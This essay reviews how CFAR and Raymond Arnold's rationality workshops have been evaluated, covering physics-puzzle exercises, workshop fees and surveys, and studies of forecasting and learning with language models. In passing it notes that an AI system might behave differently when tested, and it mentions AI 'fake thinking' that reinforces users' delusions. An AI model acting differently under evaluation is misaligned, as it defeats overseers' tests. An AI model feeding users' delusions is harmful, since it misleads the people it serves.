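CFAR's 2012 trial and its 2015 survey were experimental tests, but neither produced useful results on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

A month later, in *Mandatory Secret Identities*, Yudkowsky proposed a rule for rationality teachers. As *Comment reply* summarises it, they should also do other difficult work well enough to earn respect for it, and nobody should be respected more for teaching rationality than for that other work. If an instructor also designs bridges, for example, faults in the bridges will reveal her carelessness even if her students admire her.

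The rule tests teachers better than it tests techniques. A good engineer may succeed because of talent and experience but wrongly credit a habit, which she then teaches to others.

### Why CFAR didn't follow the advice

From 2012 to 2020, full-time staff did most of CFAR's teaching and curriculum development. Salamon wrote in 2022 that they kept or dropped classes based on how useful they themselves found them, how much students liked them, and whether they approved of the changes they saw in students. They paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop.

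She thought most groups would have done the same. Even in a group that values testing, it is easier to look as though one has tested a technique than to test it. Testing on real work is slow, and the result may be disappointing. If one instructor spends six months finding out whether an exercise helps programmers fix bugs, while another writes five enjoyable classes, the second will have more to teach and will probably get more attention.

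Salamon had hoped that guests would supply the tests by using the techniques to pursue their own goals. She came to think that in pursuing most of these goals, people get rewarded sooner for influencing others, or themselves, than for being right. A doctoral student who learns to speak confidently may get praise the same week, but may not find out for years that her main result is wrong. Salamon now prefers tests in fields such as mathematics, programming and woodwork. She also considers science a good test, but thinks a reputation for good science is less reliable.

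Another difficulty is that people who change how they think also change the judgment they will use to evaluate the change. Salamon had heard from several adults who had decided as children never to get angry, often to avoid resembling an angry parent. Someone who succeeds may lose the feeling that would have let them recognize the decision as a mistake.

### Whether AI safety is a bad subject to learn on

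Salamon had expected her fear of AI to keep CFAR honest about its techniques, because people who want humanity to survive should want ones that work. But she mostly learned whether an exercise, such as internal double crux, persuaded people, not whether it helped their research.

One exception came up in the discussion of *What's going on at CFAR?*, where she recalled that when the programmer Edward Kmett tried a class on using Focusing in research, he had a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for some time. This is only an anecdote, but it is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because Kmett had the problem before the class and enjoying the class would not have solved it.

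In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone, suggested a way to address the lack of feedback. He predicted that people could learn to think better about problems like AI risk if they first practised on problems with clear answers and then worked out how to get better feedback on problems without them.

One reader objected that this could damage alignment research, which is at such an early stage that experts don't agree on what "intelligence" or "deception" means. Researchers who want quick results may drop the most confusing questions or turn them into mathematics too soon. The reader's example was Charles Darwin, who set out on the *Beagle* believing that species never change and couldn't have used a score to measure his progress toward a question he hadn't yet thought of asking.

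Arnold replied that he was talking about training, and that researchers didn't have to choose their projects by the same standard. He also thought the harm the reader feared was already happening, because many people preferred experiments on current AI systems, which gave quick results, and neglected harder problems that might matter more. He wanted to give people an alternative to choosing a direction, exploring it for years and hoping they had good taste. Another critic, who mostly sided with the first, admitted that the physicist Michael Faraday was a difficult case for their view, because he got excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding new questions.

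Arnold is right that alignment is a bad place to find out whether one reasons well, because a student may never learn of her mistakes there and her teachers may share them. But the critics have a serious doubt about whether skills practised on other problems transfer. In the examples one critic had seen, people practised on simple video games or already solved science problems, and the critic suspected that this mainly made them better at similar problems.

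### A physics puzzle

Arnold thought that CFAR and Leverage had started from large, vague goals and looked for exercises that came somewhat closer to being testable. He started from the other end, with the textbook *Thinking Physics*, whose multiple-choice puzzles require little mathematics. *Solve Thinking Physics* sets out the exercise and suggests several puzzles, including one called "The Expansion of Nothing". A student called Priya might do it like this:

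1. She reads the question. A metal disc has a round hole in the middle. Someone heats the disc until the metal expands by 1%. Does the hole get bigger, get smaller or stay the same?
2. She thinks alone for 20 minutes. She pictures the metal swelling into the hole, and writes down 60% for smaller, 25% for bigger and 15% for no change.
3. She spends 20 minutes with a friend, who asks what would happen to a circle drawn on a solid disc. It would grow with the rest of the metal. If someone then cut out the piece inside the circle, it would leave a hole of the larger size. Priya changes her answer to 95% for bigger, 3% for smaller and 2% for no change.
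4. She looks up the solution. The hole gets bigger, so one that was 10 centimetres across is now 10.1.
5. She and her friend spend another 20 minutes on how she could have solved it sooner. She had thought about the metal moving inwards but forgotten that the rim of the hole also gets longer. Next time a gap confuses her, she will try filling it in.

Priya has to give a probability to every answer so that she can't tell herself afterwards that she had more or less known it. Arnold aimed to be 95% sure of an answer and to be right about 95% of the time. But he told people to judge themselves mainly by what they had learned about thinking.

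He expected to need six to eight weeks to improve significantly, but stopped after two. In his final test he got four out of five questions right. Five questions are too few to show that he had become much better, as he believed. Someone who gets only 60% of such questions right would get at least four out of five about a third of the time, and someone who is right 95% of the time would still make at least one mistake in 23% of such tests.

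A reader tried a similar method on the puzzle game Snakebird and, after about ten more hours of play, beat six bonus levels that had seemed impossible, though mostly by playing for fun. Arnold had less success with the action game Downwell. In *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* (Raemon is his user name), he reported that a month of hard practice had not made him as good as he wanted to be. The question mark in the title refers to the distinction between deliberate practice, which follows methods that experts have already worked out, and purposeful practice, in which people have to find their own. Nobody has worked out such methods for thinking about unsolved problems, so Arnold's students usually have to rely on purposeful practice.

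Textbook puzzles also allow any number of attempts, whereas Yudkowsky and others fear that people will get only one attempt at controlling a very powerful AI. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes an exercise meant to resemble that situation, in which players try to roll a ball down a ramp and into a cup. They may measure anything and try out parts of the run, but they get only one complete attempt. The result is clear within minutes, but an AI system, unlike a ball, might behave differently when tested.

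### Arnold's workshops and their results

Arnold's later teaching focused more on making plans. The introduction to his series of posts, *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, gives the example of people who predict how their plans will turn out and learn how far to trust those predictions. A researcher might write that she is 80% sure an experiment will work by Friday, and that she will drop the project if it doesn't. After fifty such predictions, she can check whether about 80% of the ones she gave 80% came true.

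In *Fractal Strategy workshop report*, Arnold favoured five days of classes followed by weekly coaching, as a compromise between a three-month course and a single workshop with no follow-up. He wasn't offering the coaching at the time, because it was expensive and he was still changing the course.

After about two years, he had put six or seven months of full-time work into the project and run six workshops for about four people each. People paid $200 for the first one. At the time they valued it at $800 on average, and six months later at $1,100, though some had got little from it. Early replies suggested that a later group would give a lower figure. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* put the workshop's value between $1,000 and $10,000, and speculated that someone who tried really hard to adopt its methods might gain more than $100,000.

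These figures are disappointing for a project that began as an attempt to do better than satisfaction surveys. They show that people were glad they had paid, as CFAR's guests were. One reader of a participant's report wasn't convinced that planning moves in a puzzle game is much like planning at work, and would have been more impressed if the tools had helped people solve large problems they had been stuck on for some time.

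Arnold had described a much better test in 2023. Many people would work for several months on hard problems from very different fields, in a random order, while predicting which of their approaches would succeed. Half of them might get a certain biology problem in the first week and the other half in the tenth, after practising only on physics and programming. If the second half did better, they would have learned something that transfers between fields. A separate group that didn't take the course would show how much people improve without it.

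Nobody has run this test, which would take up a lot of talented people's time. Arnold still considers it the right ambition, but now thinks it matters more that people find out whether the training helps in their own jobs, because an average result wouldn't tell any one person what to do. Arnold is right about the average result, but people also get better at their jobs without training. Another organiser of rationality meetups observed that a ten-year-old who knows Bayes' theorem may beat another ten-year-old at a card game, while both lose to a twenty-year-old with more experience and money.

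In 2023 Arnold said he would consider the project to be failing, and probably give it up, if within six months it hadn't produced exercises much better than the physics puzzles. He has produced different exercises, but only a test of transfer could show that they are better. The central idea would have failed if people did no better on the biology problem in the tenth week than in the first, even if they enjoyed the course. It would also have failed if researchers made weekly predictions about their projects for a year and got no more accurate.

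### CFAR without the AI justification

Arnold kept the aim of helping with AI risk and looked for better tests, while Salamon stopped using AI risk to justify the training. CFAR's return began with a small workshop. Kingsley (2025) writes in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* that he noticed a summer camp was looking for sessions and thought of teaching a few rationality classes there. Several other instructors joined him, and the plan grew into the workshop. Afterwards they tried out more material on volunteers and announced the two pilots.

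CFAR no longer asks anyone to attend, donate or work there on the grounds that it will somehow help with AI. Salamon's new rule is that people should give time or money only for reasons they can judge for themselves, and should be able to see enough of the results to change their minds. Staff used to work more than 60 hours a week for a far-off benefit they couldn't check. She now wants working at CFAR not to make their lives worse, even in the short run.

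Guests, too, should try a technique only if it makes sense to them. Salamon compares this with learning chess. A player who loses a piece after making a move for her own reasons discovers what was wrong with those reasons, but she learns much less if she made the move because a friend recommended it. Salamon, who says she speaks from experience, also fears that people who get used to following strange instructions about their own minds in return for a vague promise about the future will be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

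About two-thirds of the material comes from the old workshops, including trigger-action plans, the inner simulator and goal factoring. The remaining third is mostly about what CFAR calls "honoring who-ness", which roughly means respecting a person's particular character, including one's own, instead of forcing it to fit a plan. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, the new classes draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that an economy uses knowledge that no single planner could have. CFAR applies this to the mind, where a conscious plan may also leave out things the rest of the person knows. In another exercise, people log the times their own behaviour surprises them. CFAR has tested the new material much less than the classic classes.

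All the instructors now have other work. Salamon says that Yudkowsky had recommended this and that she hadn't believed him. The arrangement partly satisfies his 2009 rule, although a part-time instructor isn't necessarily good at the other job.

The highest fee for the two pilots was $5,000, less than the old fee, which would be about $5,500 in today's money. Guests could ask for a refund if they decided two weeks after returning home that the workshop hadn't been worth it. The November pilot lost about $28,400. CFAR hoped to hold four workshops in 2026 and expected to lose around $130,600 on them. When it published these estimates it had $129,000, enough for about four months.

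Salamon hopes that guests' fees will eventually cover more of the cost, partly because this would give CFAR better feedback. Fees would be a better guide to whether the training works than donations from people who want recruits for AI safety. But patients also pay for treatments that don't work, which is why Yudkowsky saw psychotherapy as a warning.

The redesign therefore gives CFAR less reason to prefer exercises that make people worry about AI, but it doesn't provide a good test of which exercises improve their thinking. Rationalists traditionally judged a technique by whether it helped people form accurate beliefs and reach their stated goals. Salamon still uses accurate beliefs as a standard, but she now puts less weight on stated goals and more on pride, energy and being a whole person. This makes testing harder in one respect, because it is harder for an outsider to check whether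 someone has become more whole than whether they finished a thesis.

Salamon lists this among CFAR's unsolved problems and gives the Burning Man festival as an example of what is missing. People there experiment with drugs and with their identities, but many of them also have to repair complicated electronic sculptures in a desert without spare parts. If their new state of mind makes them careless, the sculpture won't light up. CFAR's guests have no comparable project, and she has asked readers for ideas.

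### The workshops since November 2025

Salamon found the November workshop a relief because she no longer felt that the staff were doing something to the guests. Jack Carroll, an instructor, said that he had liked the participants for the first time, having previously felt "at war". He later called this an exaggeration, explaining that he had always liked participants in many ways, but at earlier workshops had felt he was there to represent CFAR and sell its skills, and had hidden between classes. These accounts are good evidence that the workshop was more pleasant to teach, but little evidence about whether anyone there learned to reason better.

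A researcher who attended the January 2026 workshop near Austin gave a more useful account in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. The classes varied a lot. In one on question substitution (answering an easier question than the one asked), the researcher realised they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining their own. They found "who-ness" hard to understand, though some of the more experienced participants enjoyed it.

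The researcher also saved at least 20 hours on their current research by talking it through with instructors during Questing, an exercise in which one person works and another helps. CFAR needs more results like this, because the research existed before the workshop. But the researcher described the help as closer to professional advice than to a technique, and thought they could probably have got it elsewhere, although they doubted they would have asked. Because they had spent a day flying from Australia, they weren't sure the trip had been worth the time.

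In the discussion of the account, the researcher suggested comparing CFAR attendees with people who go to other rationalist gatherings, which would help separate the effect of the classes from the effect of spending a few days with people they enjoy.

CFAR planned to teach classes in the first half of its autumn 2026 workshop and help participants apply them in the second. The workshop was due to end on 4 October, so even if it went ahead, it is too recent to have shown any lasting effect. CFAR had hoped to hold four workshops that year, but this was only the second it had announced.

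Salamon would close CFAR if it couldn't cover its costs or if most participants regretted the time they spent there. Those are sensible reasons to close a business, but they wouldn't identify a workshop that people loved and that made their judgment worse. To test whether the workshop improves judgment, CFAR could choose participants at random from a list of suitable applicants and ask the others to wait a year. With 100 people in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the biggest gain in the table from the 2015 study, and detecting smaller gains would require more people. If participants' forecasts were no more accurate than those of the waiting group and their friends noticed no difference, the workshop would have failed as training, even if participants enjoyed it.

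CFAR's promise that participants will trust their own judgment needs a separate test. Instructors could privately record their opinions on a few disputed questions that no class covers, then ask participants the same questions before and after the workshop. If participants moved towards the instructors' opinions without hearing new evidence, they would still be deferring to others.

### Learning to reason with AI systems

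In a comment on *What's going on at CFAR?*, one donor argued that CFAR's plans had overlooked an important change. From 2026 onwards, the donor wrote, people will use AI systems to help them think, so good reasoning will seldom depend on human techniques alone. The donor had used Anthropic's model Claude to build adjustable timelines for working backwards from a goal, and found such models very good at rough numerical estimates but less helpful for Focusing. The donor was also familiar with "fake thinking", in which an AI system only strengthens a person's delusions.

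There is some evidence that people may perform better with help from a language model but learn less. In a study of 991 people by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, those who could consult an advanced model made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a comparison group with a weaker model. Even a version that the researchers had prompted to be overconfident helped. In a study reported in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly, but then did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

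Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so the choice of exercise matters more now. A current model can solve most textbook physics puzzles, so Priya could get a perfect score by copying its answers. She would learn more by writing down her own probabilities first, asking the model to argue against her, and then deciding which of them was right. The most useful skill might be noticing when a fluent answer is wrong, which teachers could test by mixing in answers with known mistakes.

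Few people seem to be teaching this as part of rationality training. CFAR's notice for its autumn 2026 workshop mentions the familiar classes and some new material, but not AI tools. One admirer of Arnold's work was starting a company that would use AI to make his exercises easier to remember and apply, and planned to collect data on similar methods during a research fellowship. Such a programme would need to test whether its students catch more of the AI's mistakes than untrained people using the same system. Comparing them with people who have no AI would mostly measure the effect of the AI rather than the training.
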